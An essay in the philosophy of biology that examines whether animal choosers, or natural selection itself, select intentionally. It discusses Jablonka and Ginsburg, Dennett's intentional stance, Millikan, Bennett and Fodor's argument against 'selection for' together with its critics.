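Jablonka and Ginsburg hold that conscious animals have shaped a vast range of signals, including many in organisms that are not conscious. Their clearest example is the bee orchid, whose flowers look and smell like female bees. Male bees approach the flowers and pollinate them by accident. If the males approach the most bee-like flowers more often, those flowers leave more seed, and the likeness improves over many generations. The orchid needs no mind for this, but the males must be able to perceive and compare the flowers to favour the better copies. Flowers pollinated by wind, which don't depend on animals choosing them, are colourless and scentless.

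A male bee that mistakes an orchid for a female bee wants a female bee, if he wants anything. He has no interest in orchids and would presumably leave if he realised his mistake. So a selector's mental states need not be about what it selects.

Predators also complicate the case. The nymphs of the giant prickly stick insect resemble the ants in whose nest they hatch, and the adults resemble crumpled leaves. Stick insects even rock gently when a breeze moves the leaves around them. Jablonka and Ginsburg argue that such detailed disguises could evolve only because predators could perceive complex patterns and ate the less well disguised insects. But whereas a peahen perceives the male she favours, a predator fails to notice the insects that survive, and by eating the others it makes its descendants' meals harder to find. If both cases count as mental selection, then the desires that guide selection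 can lead to a result that frustrates them.

Sometimes the animal choosing and the animal being chosen are both conscious. The male Australian peacock spider raises two brightly coloured flaps, waves a pair of legs, sways and sends out vibrations. A female may eat a male whose display doesn't excite her. Jablonka and Ginsburg expect minds to evolve in both sexes in such cases, as females become better judges and males become better at reading a female's mood.

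### Discriminating receivers and conscious ones

These examples give much stronger support to the claim that complex signals evolve only where receivers can tell the variants apart than to the claim that the receivers must be conscious. Jablonka and Ginsburg connect the two claims by arguing that an animal needs unlimited associative learning to judge complex patterns, and that any animal that has evolved such learning is conscious.

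The claim about discrimination is hard to deny, since a bee can't favour a difference that has no effect on it. But a complex signal doesn't always require a receiver that perceives the whole pattern. Suppose one predator hunts by colour, another by outline and a third by movement. Each catches only the stick insects that stand out in the one respect it detects, but the survivors will match the leaves in all three. A single bird with three simple reflexes could have the same effect.

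An animal may also be born with its preferences. A female that responds from birth to a certain song doesn't need to learn anything, so she may not need unlimited associative learning. Jablonka and Ginsburg answer that animals probably learned their preferences first, and that natural selection later made some of them partly innate. This history is plausible, but a preference that was originally learned may no longer depend on learning.

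Proponents of intentional selection have better evidence in females that visit several males in different places before they choose, or that copy the choice of a more experienced female. Such a female has to remember what a male was like when he is no longer in view. A simple reflex couldn't do that, although how many species choose this way remains an open question.

Even very fine discrimination does not prove consciousness. Noble points out that our immune system behaves in a highly targeted way without our being aware of it. It is also a selector, since the microbes it fails to recognise survive and multiply. This doesn't refute Jablonka and Ginsburg, who require much more than targeted behaviour, but it means their argument depends entirely on the link between unlimited associative learning and consciousness. Without an independent case for that link, their suggestion that complex signals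 could reveal conscious animals, even on other planets, is circular.

If the claim about discrimination holds but felt desires don't guide selection, what peahens can distinguish, remember and prefer would still help to explain what peacocks look like. Their selection would still differ from selection by frost, which doesn't compare peacocks or learn from experience. The peahens' selection might even involve intentionality. An animal that learns about signals that are no longer present must represent them somehow, so its states are plausibly about those signals whether or not it feels anything. But Jablonka and Ginsburg would lose their reason for treating the origin of consciousness as a turning point in how selection works.

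### Masking and blindsight

Birch and colleagues propose testing the link between learning and consciousness first in people, who can report what they experience. In backward masking, an experimenter shows a picture very briefly and immediately follows it with another, so the viewer doesn't consciously see the first. Birch and colleagues predict that viewers can still form simple associations with the unseen picture. For instance, viewers might learn to expect a puff of air that arrives while the picture is still there, but not one that comes after a gap. They should also be unable to learn about a new combination of features in the picture, build further associations on it, or quickly revise its value when the reward changes.

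Blindsight allows a similar test without masking. Some people with damage to the visual cortex insist they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can point to a light there when asked to guess, as *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* explains. They too should manage only the simpler forms of learning about anything that appears in the blind region.

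Other predictions concern the brain. Whatever brain activity is found to accompany conscious experience in people should also indicate that a stimulus is available for unlimited associative learning. Damage that impairs one component ability should impair the others to some extent. Damage to the hippocampus is already known to impair trace conditioning in humans, rabbits and rats. Animals that see a stimulus under conditions equivalent to masking should fail the demanding tasks but pass the easy ones.

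Some existing results are consistent with the theory. *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys* describes earlier work in which monkeys with blindsight learned a simple Pavlovian association with a signal in the affected part of their visual field. But unconscious processing is not always crude. *Sensorimotor supremacy* (Ansorge, Neumann and colleagues, 2008) reviews evidence that masked stimuli can affect people's movements, shifts of attention and even the processing of meaning. None of this is unlimited associative learning, but it makes it riskier to assume that any sophisticated use of information must be conscious.

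Learning across the senses is a harder case for the theory. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* reports a dispute over whether people can learn to associate a sight with a sound when they consciously perceive neither. One group argues that information must be conscious to cross from one sense to another. A later group presented results that seem to show such learning without consciousness. If those results hold up, combining information from several senses will be weaker evidence of consciousness than Jablonka and Ginsburg's theory requires.

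If every prediction instead succeeds, conscious experience and unlimited associative learning would go together in people, and we could reasonably, though not with certainty, extend the conclusion to peahens. But the experiments would still be about learning, not mating. A more direct test of mental selection would be whether a female can pick the better of two displays under conditions that prevent unlimited associative learning about them. If she could, her choice would not need consciousness by the theory's own standard.

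### Rival theories of consciousness

Jablonka and Ginsburg admit that many researchers reject their theory. By their account, Walter Veit and Louis Irwin would consider unlimited associative learning too demanding a requirement for consciousness, because an animal that evaluates things by how they feel is already conscious. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that feelings can function only together with perception, memory and the other capacities in their theory. If Veit and Irwin are right, mental selection would still be possible, but more animals would be capable of it and it would probably have begun earlier.

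The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's theory is a bigger problem for this argument. According to Jablonka and Ginsburg, he would accept that clever learning shows "cognitive consciousness", in which information is widely available within the brain, but deny that it shows any feeling. He attributes feeling only to some birds and mammals, based on signs such as imaginative play and an understanding of others' emotions. On his view, bees would shape orchids without feeling anything, so their choices would not count as mental selection. Peahens' choices might still count, if peahens are among the birds he thinks can feel.

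Jablonka and Ginsburg answer that unlimited associative learning already requires the sense of self central to Humphrey's theory, and that more elaborate kinds of self came later. This answer is incomplete, because Humphrey can grant that the bee must distinguish its own movements from those of the flower and still ask why drawing that distinction should feel like anything.

Higher-order theorists would also object, because they hold that a mental state is conscious only if the animal also represents that state to itself. Birch and colleagues accept that this conflicts with their own theory, but reply that nobody has given convincing evidence that such representation is needed. They may be right. Still, the list of eight capacities was meant to be common ground among people who disagree about what consciousness is, and higher-order theorists don't accept that the list is enough. How many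 animals perform mental selection, and whether bees do, depends on this dispute, which evolutionary biology can't settle by itself.

### Wanting a mate or a meal

It seems natural to object that the peahen, even if she is conscious, wants a mate and not a change in peacocks. Likewise, a bird that eats a stick insect wants a meal. Neither animal selects intentionally on McGinn's definition, because neither wants to bring a type of thing into existence.

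Jablonka and Ginsburg can accept the premises of this objection but reject its conclusion. Mental selection requires an animal to choose based on what it perceives and feels, but the animal need not think about its species or the next generation. Wallace distinguished the sorting from the change that results, and their claim concerns only the sorting.

An act can also be intentional under one description and not under another. If loud males have loud sons, a peahen that mates with the loudest male also makes the next generation slightly louder, but she may intend only to mate with him. So even if the objection is right, she may still be choosing a mate intentionally. Experiments on how animals choose are much more relevant to that question than the definition of selection is.

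McGinn could insist that selection is intentional only when the chooser aims at a new type. That would be a consistent use of the word, but it would exclude Darwin's pointer-keeper. If the keeper's selection is intentional because he chooses his dogs on purpose, then the selection by any peahen that chooses her mate on purpose is intentional too.

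## Dennett's case for treating natural selection as a reasoner

Jablonka and Ginsburg attribute minds to some of the animals that do the selecting. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett was more interested in natural selection itself, including selection by frost and hunger. He agreed with most biologists that it has no foresight or purpose. But he argued that we can understand it properly only by treating it as if it chose designs for reasons, and he thought that human thoughts ultimately get their meaning from natural selection. Both claims depend on his unusual account of what it takes to have a belief.

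### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what something will do. Suppose we want to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, we would calculate it from the state of the circuits and the laws of physics, which would take far too long to be useful. From the design stance, we assume the computer works as designed. If we know the program, we can follow its instructions to find the move without knowing anything about electrons. From the intentional stance, we ignore the program too. We treat the computer as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and we expect it to play a good move. If a pawn attacks its queen, it will probably move the queen or take the pawn.

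The design and intentional stances save work by assuming more, so they can fail in more ways. If a circuit burns out, we have to go back to the physics. If the computer plays badly, we may have to read the program.

Anyone can take the intentional stance towards anything, so Dennett needed a way to tell real believers from the rest. His test is whether the stance makes prediction much easier and reveals patterns we would otherwise miss. In *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, the philosopher Christopher von Bülow (2014) gives an example that fails the test. We could say that an oxygen atom bonds with two hydrogen atoms because it wants to complete its electron shell, but we can predict the bond about as easily without mentioning wants.

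A belief in this sense need not be represented anywhere inside the believer. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Ruth Millikan discusses Dennett's remark that a chess computer may think it ought to get its queen out early, although its program contains no such instruction. It is enough that the computer constantly plays that way. Dennett could therefore consider natural selection a possible reasoner even though it represents nothing.

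### Reasons that nobody had

When a predator comes near, a ground-nesting bird may flutter about as if it had a broken wing, which can draw the predator away from its chicks. In 1983 Dennett wrote out the reasoning that would justify this behavior, in a passage that von Bülow quotes. The bird can't defend its chicks if the predator finds them, and the predator soon will unless something distracts it. The predator would chase the parent if it thought it could catch her. It would think so if she seemed unable to fly, so she should pretend to have a broken wing.

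The reasoning is good, but it involves thinking about what the predator thinks, and Dennett didn't believe the bird had ever gone through it. The reasoning still explains why the display exists. Birds that fooled predators kept more of their chicks alive, so the tendency to perform the display spread. It would not have spread for this reason if predators had taken no interest in injured birds. Dennett asked who had recognised the reason, if neither the bird nor its ancestors had, and answered: "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody." He used the term "free-floating rationale" for a reason why a trait is good that no creature ever had in mind.

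An animal can also grasp part of the reason for what it does. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, surely with no idea that it is getting rid of rivals for food. A cold-blooded murderer knows exactly what he is doing and why. Dennett thought that many cases lie between these two, and that only research can show how much of the reason the animal grasps. A peahen might want a vigorous male without any idea that vigorous fathers have healthy chicks (if they do). She would then have her own reason for mating with him, but the reason peahens have this taste would be free-floating.

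Dennett thought that biologists look for free-floating rationales all the time. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990), he imagines a biologist who wonders why certain birds lay four eggs. She assumes there is a good reason and works out what would have to be true for five eggs to be too many and three too few, using estimates of the food available, the energy each egg requires and the chicks' chances of survival. If a prediction fails, she looks for something she left out before concluding that the bird is badly designed. Similarly, when we ask why John declined an invitation, we begin by assuming that he had a reason that seemed good to him. Dennett concluded that adaptationism, the practice of explaining traits as good solutions to problems, is the intentional stance applied to evolution. The philosopher Samir Okasha calls this type 2 agential thinking, which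 treats natural selection as the agent, whereas type 1 treats the evolved organisms as the agents.

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had objected that a biologist can always make up a story about why a trait is useful. Dennett admitted that a plausible story is no proof, but replied that a false one will sooner or later lead to a false prediction. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't show that there is always a good reason for a trait. If a bird simply lays too many eggs, a biologist who adds a new factor after every failed prediction will never discover it.

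### Borrowed meaning

In his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett made the stronger claim that human intentionality is derived. Many philosophers distinguish original from derived intentionality. The words in an encyclopedia are about things only because people use them to inform each other, so their intentionality is derived. Our thoughts seem to be about things without such help, so their intentionality seems original. John Searle held that computers have only derived intentionality, and both Jerry Fodor and Dennett accepted this about artefacts, but Dennett argued that it is true of humans as well.

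Dennett's simplest example is a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. If it accepts a metal slug, we call that a mistake, but only because its owners want quarters. For many years, Panama's quarter-balboas had the same size, weight and metal as American quarters. If a company in Panama chose the same machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, then accepting an American quarter would be the mistake. The meaning of the machine's "accept" state would have changed without any change inside the machine.

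A second example is much more sophisticated. Suppose you want to see the 25th century, so you have yourself frozen inside a robot that will protect you until 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with rival robots while you sleep, so it must make its own plans. Some of these plans may even harm you. A believer in original intentionality has to say that the robot still only borrows its goals from you. But Richard Dawkins had described living things as survival machines that evolved to preserve genes. On that description we are in the same position as the robot. Dennett's argument runs roughly as follows:

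1. An artefact's states mean something only because of the purposes for which people made it or use it, however clever it is.
2. Natural selection designed us, much as engineers design a robot.
3. What natural selection designed our mental states to do settles what they mean, just as the engineers' purposes settle what the robot's states mean.
4. So our intentionality derives from the intentionality of natural selection.

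Searle and Fodor accept the premise about artefacts but believe that our thoughts have a meaning of their own. Like most of Dennett's other critics, they deny that selection gives our thoughts meaning the way engineers give meaning to a robot's states.

If Dennett is right, there is often no exact fact about what a mental state means. Animals from fish to humans have special circuits that respond to patterns with left-right symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because almost the only thing in nature with such symmetry is another animal facing you. The fish's circuit might therefore mean "symmetrical pattern", "predator", or "predator, rival or mate". Dennett thought that nothing could settle the choice beyond what we can learn about how the circuit normally helps the fish. He thought the same about human beliefs whenever two interpretations work equally well.

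In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed the claim that we are survival machines, since the biology behind it was uncontroversial. He may be right about the biology, but philosophers were also being asked to accept a conclusion about what thoughts mean, and agreement among biologists about how bodies evolved doesn't establish that conclusion.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, challenges the comparison between natural selection and a designer on biological grounds. If someone designs a corkscrew to open wine bottles, that is enough to explain why opening bottles is its function. But the selection that shaped your heart acted on your ancestors' hearts, so their history can give your heart a function only if yours is the same type of thing. Nanay asks what makes them the same type. Answering that both have the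 function of pumping blood would be circular. Shape can't define the type, because a fish's heart looks very different from a crocodile's, and a malformed heart is still a heart. Descent isn't enough either, because an eagle's wing comes from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian but is not a foreleg. Nanay thinks that counting only recent ancestors also fails, because we can't say how recent without asking what selection favoured the trait for, which makes the explanation circular again.

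Nanay's objection is a real difficulty for Dennett, but it would equally undermine the claim that hearts have the function of pumping blood because selection favoured them for doing so. Philosophers who accept that claim need an answer to the objection, and Dennett could use the same one.

Von Bülow raises a simpler problem. Dennett welcomed the fact that the chain of borrowed meaning ends in "a blind and unrepresenting source". Von Bülow agrees that the source must be blind, but sees no reason to call it intentional. If a mindless process can produce minds, their intentionality needn't come from any earlier intentionality. This seems right, because the robot's makers had purposes to give it, while Dennett said that natural selection operates with none. Dennett could answer that the engineers' purposes are also only patterns we find by taking the intentional stance. Whether natural selection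 is intentional would then depend on whether we really need that stance to understand it.

### Breeders and Martians

People evolved too, so Dennett treats artificial selection as a special case of natural selection in which human minds help determine which animals and plants reproduce. His examples are the short legs of dachshunds and Black Angus cattle and the thick skins of tomatoes. In these cases somebody had the reason in mind, so the rationale was not free-floating.

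He then asks whether anyone could tell the difference afterwards. He imagines sending Martian biologists a laying hen, a Pekingese dog, a barn swallow and a cheetah, and asking them which ones breeders had produced. They might notice that the hen neglects her eggs and that the Pekingese could hardly survive alone. But they might take the barn swallow for a pet because it likes to nest on buildings, and they might decide that the cheetah was wild because of features that breeders have also given greyhounds.

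All the biologists Dennett asked agreed that artificial selection leaves no sure marks. A breeder who wanted to be found out could leave a signature, as the Houston company NovaGene did when it spelled out NQVAGENE, a near version of its name, in the genetic code of its products. Foresight might also leave a trace, because a breeder can preserve a useless intermediate form for the sake of its descendants, whereas natural selection can't plan ahead. Even then, the lineage might have skipped the useless stage through one lucky mutation.

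So whether a selector had aims is a fact about the past, and the animals it produced may show no sign of it. In the earlier example, the fox, the peahen and the breeder all lengthened tails by the same amount.

Dennett's view also limits the breeder's authority over what a trait is for. He argues that an inventor is just another user of the invention. Old flat-irons now serve as doorstops, and it hardly matters what their makers intended. By the same reasoning, if a breeder gave a dog short legs for going down burrows and its owners now keep it for its looks, the breeder's plan doesn't settle what the legs are for, only what he hoped they would be for.

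The title of Dennett's *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* comes from a critic who complained in 1868 that, according to Darwin, one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how. Dennett thought this was exactly what Darwin had discovered. He credited Alan Turing with a similar discovery, that a machine can calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett later called this idea "competence without comprehension". Natural selection produces good designs without understanding them, and the understanding that a breeder has is one of its much later products.

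The phrase describes natural selection better than "Mother Nature" does, because it makes clear that the process produces the results we would expect from a good reasoner without any reasoning.

### Does biology need Mother Nature?

In Sober's terms, there was "selection for" the heart's pumping but not for its thumping noise. Dennett thought that anyone who accepts this distinction already treats natural selection as something that discriminates between reasons. He conceded that we could describe every case without such language, but thought the descriptions would be so long and detailed that we would miss the pattern.

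In 1993 the philosopher Jon Ringen denied that "selection for" needs an intentional reading at all. The example of the fox supports him. Suppose that long-tailed males are also brighter, and that the fox sometimes gets only a mouthful of tail. To find out whether selection is for length or for brightness, we ask what would happen if one changed without the other. If dull long-tailed males would escape as often as bright ones, while bright short-tailed males would not, then selection is for length. This is a question about causes, and we can answer it without supposing that anybody, even metaphorically, preferred long tails. (Fodor later argued that only minds or laws of nature can select for a trait.)

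Ringen also thought that a truly purposive system would respond suitably to new circumstances, and that natural selection can't be relied on to do so because it can favour a useful variation only if one happens to arise. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, accepts this but denies that it separates selection from human designers. Dull engineers stick to their habits and may never think of a good idea, though they will use one if it occurs to them. Cleverer engineers do better, but none is perfectly responsive to reasons, so Dennett sees only differences of degree. The comparison shows that a reasoner need not be perfectly responsive. But it doesn't follow that we have to describe selection as a reasoner, because the test with the tails works whether or not selection resembles an engineer.

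Von Bülow applies the intentional stance to natural selection and finds no use for the half of it that attributes beliefs. We might say that Mother Nature "wants" animals to reproduce and "believes" that good eyesight helps them. We need beliefs to explain what a real agent does because beliefs can be false. A driver who wants to stop may press the clutch because he thinks it is the brake. Mother Nature could be wrong about eyesight only if, say, lightning kept striking the animals that could see best. Such bad luck might affect a few animals, but hardly thousands of them over many generations. In the long run, what Mother Nature "believes" about eyesight is just what is true about it, so we need only mention the facts.

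This needs a small qualification, because harmful traits do sometimes spread by chance, especially in small populations. But we explain those cases by chance, not by a mistaken belief of Mother Nature's, so von Bülow's conclusion still holds. Millikan similarly thinks it adds nothing to say that Nature wanted an animal to see and believed a lens would enable it to. She thinks biologists need to talk about functions and purposes, but not about anything resembling beliefs or inferences in Nature.

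Von Bülow would give up even the idea that natural selection has a function. He proposes a "selection stance", in which we assume only that some process keeps favouring items with more of a certain quality, and that the quality therefore increases. We could take this stance towards a population of birds, an immune system, or a computer program that breeds solutions to a problem. To understand the broken-wing display, we also have to think about what a predator might believe, but then we take the intentional stance towards the predator, which may well have beliefs, and not towards natural selection.

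On this view the bird's display still has a reason, because pretending to be injured protects chicks whether or not anybody notices that it does. Von Bülow suspects that Dennett brought in Mother Nature because he thought a real reason needs someone to appreciate it. If so, Dennett's own answer, "nobody", was better.

### Does meaning need a history?

Dennett and Millikan both explain the mind by natural selection, but they disagree about which stance is more basic. Dennett thought we interpret all design, including nature's, from the intentional stance. Millikan thinks the intentional stance works only because of design. Suppose you can see only a small corner of a sheet of paper, and the ink marks there look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You would be foolish to expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city unless you thought someone had made it as a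 map. Similarly, a few sensible actions are no reason to expect more unless something has made the creature sensible. We can rely on animals to keep behaving rationally because selection favoured ancestors that did.

Millikan also thinks that what selection favoured is usually fairly definite. Biologists may never find out which of two advantages caused a trait to spread, but she points out that "indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history". Sometimes there is no single answer. The size of a peacock's train, for example, may be a compromise between attracting a mate and being able to fly. She also allows that there is sometimes no definite answer to how abstractly we should describe what an organ responds to. But vagueness about one trait or organ doesn't spread to the others, as it might if Nature had a network of beliefs and desires that we could interpret in several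 ways.

Dennett had already taken the opposite view, writing that even a complete history of a trait would leave open questions about its rationale. Millikan has the better argument, at least for evolved functions. Suppose the symmetry detectors in fish spread mostly because they helped fish escape predators and partly because they helped them find mates. We may have no single word for the detectors' function, but it is hard to see what question this history would leave unanswered.

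Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, doubts that we need an animal's evolutionary history to find out what it thinks. People attributed beliefs and desires to animals for centuries before anyone had heard of evolution. Dennett's best argument for using that history concerns mistakes. An animal that catches flies may sometimes swallow a fly-sized piece of bark that the wind blows past. It may think each time that it is getting a fly, and sometimes be wrong, or it may think only that it is getting something small and dark, and never be wrong. Dennett would decide between these by asking why the behaviour evolved. If selection favoured it because it brought in flies, then swallowing the bark is a mistake.

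Bennett would look at what else the animal does. If it has several other ways of catching flies and ignores bark in other circumstances, then it wants flies and not bark. We can therefore say it made a mistake, without knowing anything about its ancestors.

This method works only for animals whose behaviour is varied enough. Bennett thinks we should speak of wants and beliefs only when they unify actions that otherwise have little in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, a simple reflex explains its behaviour. If an animal runs, climbs, swims or kills, depending on the situation, these actions may have nothing in common except that they tend to bring it food. Dennett's drinks machine fails this requirement. We can't say which coins it accepts by mistake without referring to its owners' wishes, but Bennett thinks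 we can't conclude anything about animals from this, because the machine does too little for the idea of a mistake to apply.

Dennett replied that he had deliberately chosen a very simple machine so that nobody would disagree about what to say. He challenged his opponents to show which features of more complicated cases allow us to use other principles. He also warned that one theorist may see only a list of separate reflexes where another sees a single goal. The warning is fair, but Bennett's fly-catcher largely meets the challenge, because it interacts with flies and bark in other ways that we can check, and the machine does nothing comparable. Bennett accepts that some beliefs will still have no exact content.

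Bennett gives evolution a role close to the one Millikan gives it. If we have seen an animal get food by running and climbing, we may expect it to dig for food when the situation requires it, but only if we have some reason to think its food-getting habits are more than a coincidence. Selection could provide that reason, because the animal's ancestors survived by getting food, and so could the animal's own learning. Dennett agreed with this and said he couldn't yet see how it differed from his own view. The difference is that Bennett uses evolution to explain why an animal will keep pursuing a goal, not to decide which goal it has. If Bennett is right, an experimenter can find out what a peahen wants by varying the males in front of her, without first discovering why peahens came to want it.

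## Fodor's argument that only minds or laws can select for a trait

Whether a fox selects for long tails or for bright ones depends on what would happen to a bird that had one without the other. Ringen considered this an ordinary question about causes. But if every long tail in the population is also bright, no fox meets such a bird, and Jerry Fodor doubted that selection could then be for one trait rather than the other. He argued in *Against Darwinism* that only a mind or a law of nature could determine which trait was selected for. He repeated the argument in a 2007 essay for the London Review of Books and later in *What Darwin Got Wrong*, written with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini.

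Fodor was an atheist and did not dispute the common ancestry of species. He rejected only the idea that natural selection explains why organisms have the traits they have. He first criticized evolutionary psychology, which treats many human beliefs and desires as adaptations. As he worked on it, he decided that the problem was the idea of adaptation itself.

### Frogs, flies and specks

Frogs snap at flies and eat them. Suppose that in one pond every fly is a small dark speck and every moving speck is a fly. Frogs that snap at these things eat well and leave more offspring, so the habit spreads. Every snap that caught a fly also caught a speck, so the frogs' history fits the claim that selection favoured the habit for catching specks just as well as the claim, which seems more natural, that selection favoured it for catching flies. The difference matters once somebody flicks an airgun pellet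 past a frog and the frog snaps at it, because the snap is a mistake if the frog is after flies but not if it is after specks.

Fodor used the frog example against teleological theories of mental content, which try to explain how a brain state can be about something. According to these theories, what a state is about depends at least partly on the function of the systems that produce or use it. Most of their defenders take a system's function to be what it was selected for in the past.

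Teleological theories are attractive because they allow for mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Joan sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. If a mental state were about whatever causes it, Joan's would be about cats or small foxes, so she would be right, and by the same reasoning nobody could ever be wrong. But if her state is about what it has the function of detecting, and its function is to detect cats, she is wrong about the fox.

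Fodor thought this explanation was circular. Reports of beliefs are intensional (with an "s"), and so are statements about what selection was for. A theory that uses the second to explain the first therefore presupposes the feature it was supposed to explain. This would not matter if we could explain "selection for" in some other way, but Fodor's main argument is that we can't.

### The argument in seven steps

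1. "Selection for" is an intensional context. Even if exactly the same animals have traits A and B, it can be true that selection was for A and false that it was for B.
2. If A and B always occur together, they have the same history of success, because every animal that did well with A also did well with B.
3. So the difference between selection for A and selection for B must lie in what would have happened if the traits had come apart.
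4. Only two things could settle what would have happened: the intentions of an agent that does the selecting, or a law about which trait wins.
5. Natural selection has no agent.
6. There are no laws of selection.
7. So nothing makes it true that natural selection was for A rather than B, and the theory of natural selection can't explain why organisms have the traits they have.

The Price equation illustrates the second step. Suppose the four males in the earlier example, whose tails were 10, 20, 30 and 40 cm long, also had brightness scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Average tail length and average brightness would then both rise by 30%, so these figures cannot be used to tell which trait was selected for.

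Fodor illustrates selection by agents with Granny, who breeds zinnias to sell at market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots. Granny is still selecting for market value, because that is what she has in mind, and she would keep flowers with short roots if they sold better. In the London Review of Books, Fodor asks whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings. If someone had bred the bears, we could ask the breeder which trait they were selecting for. Fodor thought Darwin's comparison with breeders had misled him on this point, because nature, unlike a breeder, has no mind.

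### Laws about which trait wins

The sixth step needs more argument than the fifth. A law about a trait would have to apply wherever the trait occurs, and Fodor thinks a trait's value depends far too much on circumstances for there to be such a law. Being green helps an animal hide if its background is green. Even then, its color may make it hard for mates to find.

Fodor objects that no general rule links a trait such as size to fitness. Neither small nor big animals are generally fitter, and the world contains a great many of both. Exceptions alone wouldn't be his objection, since he thinks that every science outside basic physics has laws that hold only when other things are equal.

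Fodor compares evolutionary explanations to explanations of how people got rich. We can explain how Genghis Khan got rich and how Andrew Carnegie did, but no theory of getting rich covers them both. He thinks good evolutionary explanations are historical in the same way. Mud may explain why Napoleon lost at Waterloo, even though no law connects mud with defeat. Likewise, "Miss Peahen" may have chosen "Mr. Peacock" for his conspicuous tail, even though no law about conspicuous tails applies to both peacocks and mice.

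Ventura, in *Against Fodor*, replies that a trait has fitness only relative to an environment. He imagines fruit flies whose predators easily spot pale flies against dark foliage, and supposes that the genes for a dark body also make a fly move erratically. If the foliage and predators stay the same, dark flies will tend to do better every time, which is enough to make a prediction.

This is a regularity about certain flies in certain foliage, which is much less than Fodor wanted from a law, but it is hard to see why we need more. According to Ventura, Dennett and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith partly agreed with Fodor in 2008 that evolutionary biology should not try to explain things by general laws. So we can grant Fodor the fifth and sixth steps and ask whether minds and laws are the only options.

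### Sober's sorting toy

Elliott Sober explained his distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" with a child's toy. A closed cylinder contains balls of several sizes, and plates with holes divide it into levels. The holes get smaller towards the bottom, so when a child shakes the cylinder, only the smallest balls fall all the way. All the smallest balls are green, and none of the others are. There is selection *of* green balls, since they reach the bottom, but selection *for* small size.

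According to Sober's definition, which the philosopher Tim Lewens quoted in a letter to the London Review of Books, there is selection for a property when having it causes success in survival and reproduction. We can test whether the toy selects for size or color by repainting the balls. A small ball painted red still falls to the bottom, and a large ball painted green stays at the top. The size of the holes explains both results, so we don't need to suppose that the child wants small balls at the bottom or that there is a general law about how small things fare.

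We can do the same with the birds. Suppose that an experimenter dulls the feathers of some long-tailed males and brightens those of some short-tailed ones, then lets the fox loose. The results, which are invented, might be these:

| Male | Sons |
|---|---|
| Long, bright tail | 2 |
| Long, dull tail | 2 |
| Short, bright tail | 0 |
| Short, dull tail | 0 |

If we count a long tail as 1 and a short one as 0, the covariance of tail length with number of sons is 0.5. The covariance for brightness, counted the same way, is 0. The two traits had the same covariance with number of sons before the experiment, but now only length covaries with it, so selection turns out to be for length.

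In a footnote, Fodor discusses Sober's toy, in which round red pebbles pass through round holes. He accepts that selection there is for shape, and that the toy's structure determines which other pebbles would have passed through. But he objects that the toy would work the same way with only one pebble in it, whereas Darwinian selection always involves competition.

That is true of the machine, but it doesn't help Fodor. Whether a bird escapes when a fox bites its tail also depends on the bird and the fox, and would even if there were no other birds. Competition comes in when we compare how many offspring different birds leave, and some mechanism produces each of those numbers. By admitting that a mechanism can settle what would have happened, Fodor supplied a third option besides minds and laws, which his fourth step rules out.

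### What the test does

Several letters to the London Review of Books made the same point with other examples. The philosopher Simon Blackburn observed that eyes make an animal slightly heavier because they contain proteins called crystallins, but the advantage comes from sensitivity to light, not the extra weight. Lewens noticed that Fodor relied on this distinction himself. In a long experiment on silver foxes, breeders selected for tameness and also got floppy ears and curly tails. Fodor wrote that curly tails don't increase fitness and are merely linked to tameness, which is a claim about what causes success.

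Fodor replied that his critics had confused how biologists find out which trait mattered with how selection itself could single out that trait. Biologists can find out by thinking about hares or by dyeing bears, but no hares or dyes were involved when polar bears evolved. Fodor wrote that selection "doesn't focus: it just happens," whereas biologists can run such experiments because they have minds.

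How we know something is different from what makes it true, and Blackburn's letter does begin by asking how we know. But the toy example addresses both questions. Painting a ball helps us discover which property mattered, but that property mattered already, because the holes were too small for the large balls before anyone painted one. In the same way, the foxes had teeth and the birds had loose feathers before the experimenter arrived.

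In his last reply, in January 2008, Fodor conceded that whiteness and camouflage would have had different effects in orange surroundings, and that experiments could tell them apart. He now made only the much weaker claim that the *theory* of natural selection doesn't distinguish them. But a general theory rarely settles a particular case without further facts. We can't work out the size of the holes in the toy from the law of gravity alone either, and nobody considers that a flaw in the law.

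A review of *What Darwin Got Wrong* in Prospect found a similar gap in the argument. Selection can't keep the heart's pumping and discard its thumping noise, but the two still differ in a relevant way, because only the pumping helps an animal survive.

### Harnad's exchange with Fodor

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad took up the argument after Fodor lectured on it in Montreal. In *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*, he replied line by line to Fodor's short summary of it. Harnad saw no dilemma, because he thought Darwin had meant something fairly simple by selection. In his view, inherited traits that help their bearers reproduce become more common, and other traits that happen to be linked to them spread with them until they do some harm.

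When two traits are linked, geneticists try to unlink them to find out which one made the difference. Harnad compares this to work with pigeons. If a pigeon has learned to peck at a green triangle, we can show it a green square and a red triangle to find out whether it learned to respond to the color or the shape.

Fodor suspected that Darwin had committed a "fallacy of subtraction" by starting with breeding, taking away the breeder and assuming that selection would remain. Harnad (2009) replies in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* that breeding is a special case of natural selection, a view he shares with Dennett. In breeding, human tastes are part of an animal's environment, much as predators are in the wild. Taking away the breeder therefore removes one kind of environment but doesn't stop selection.

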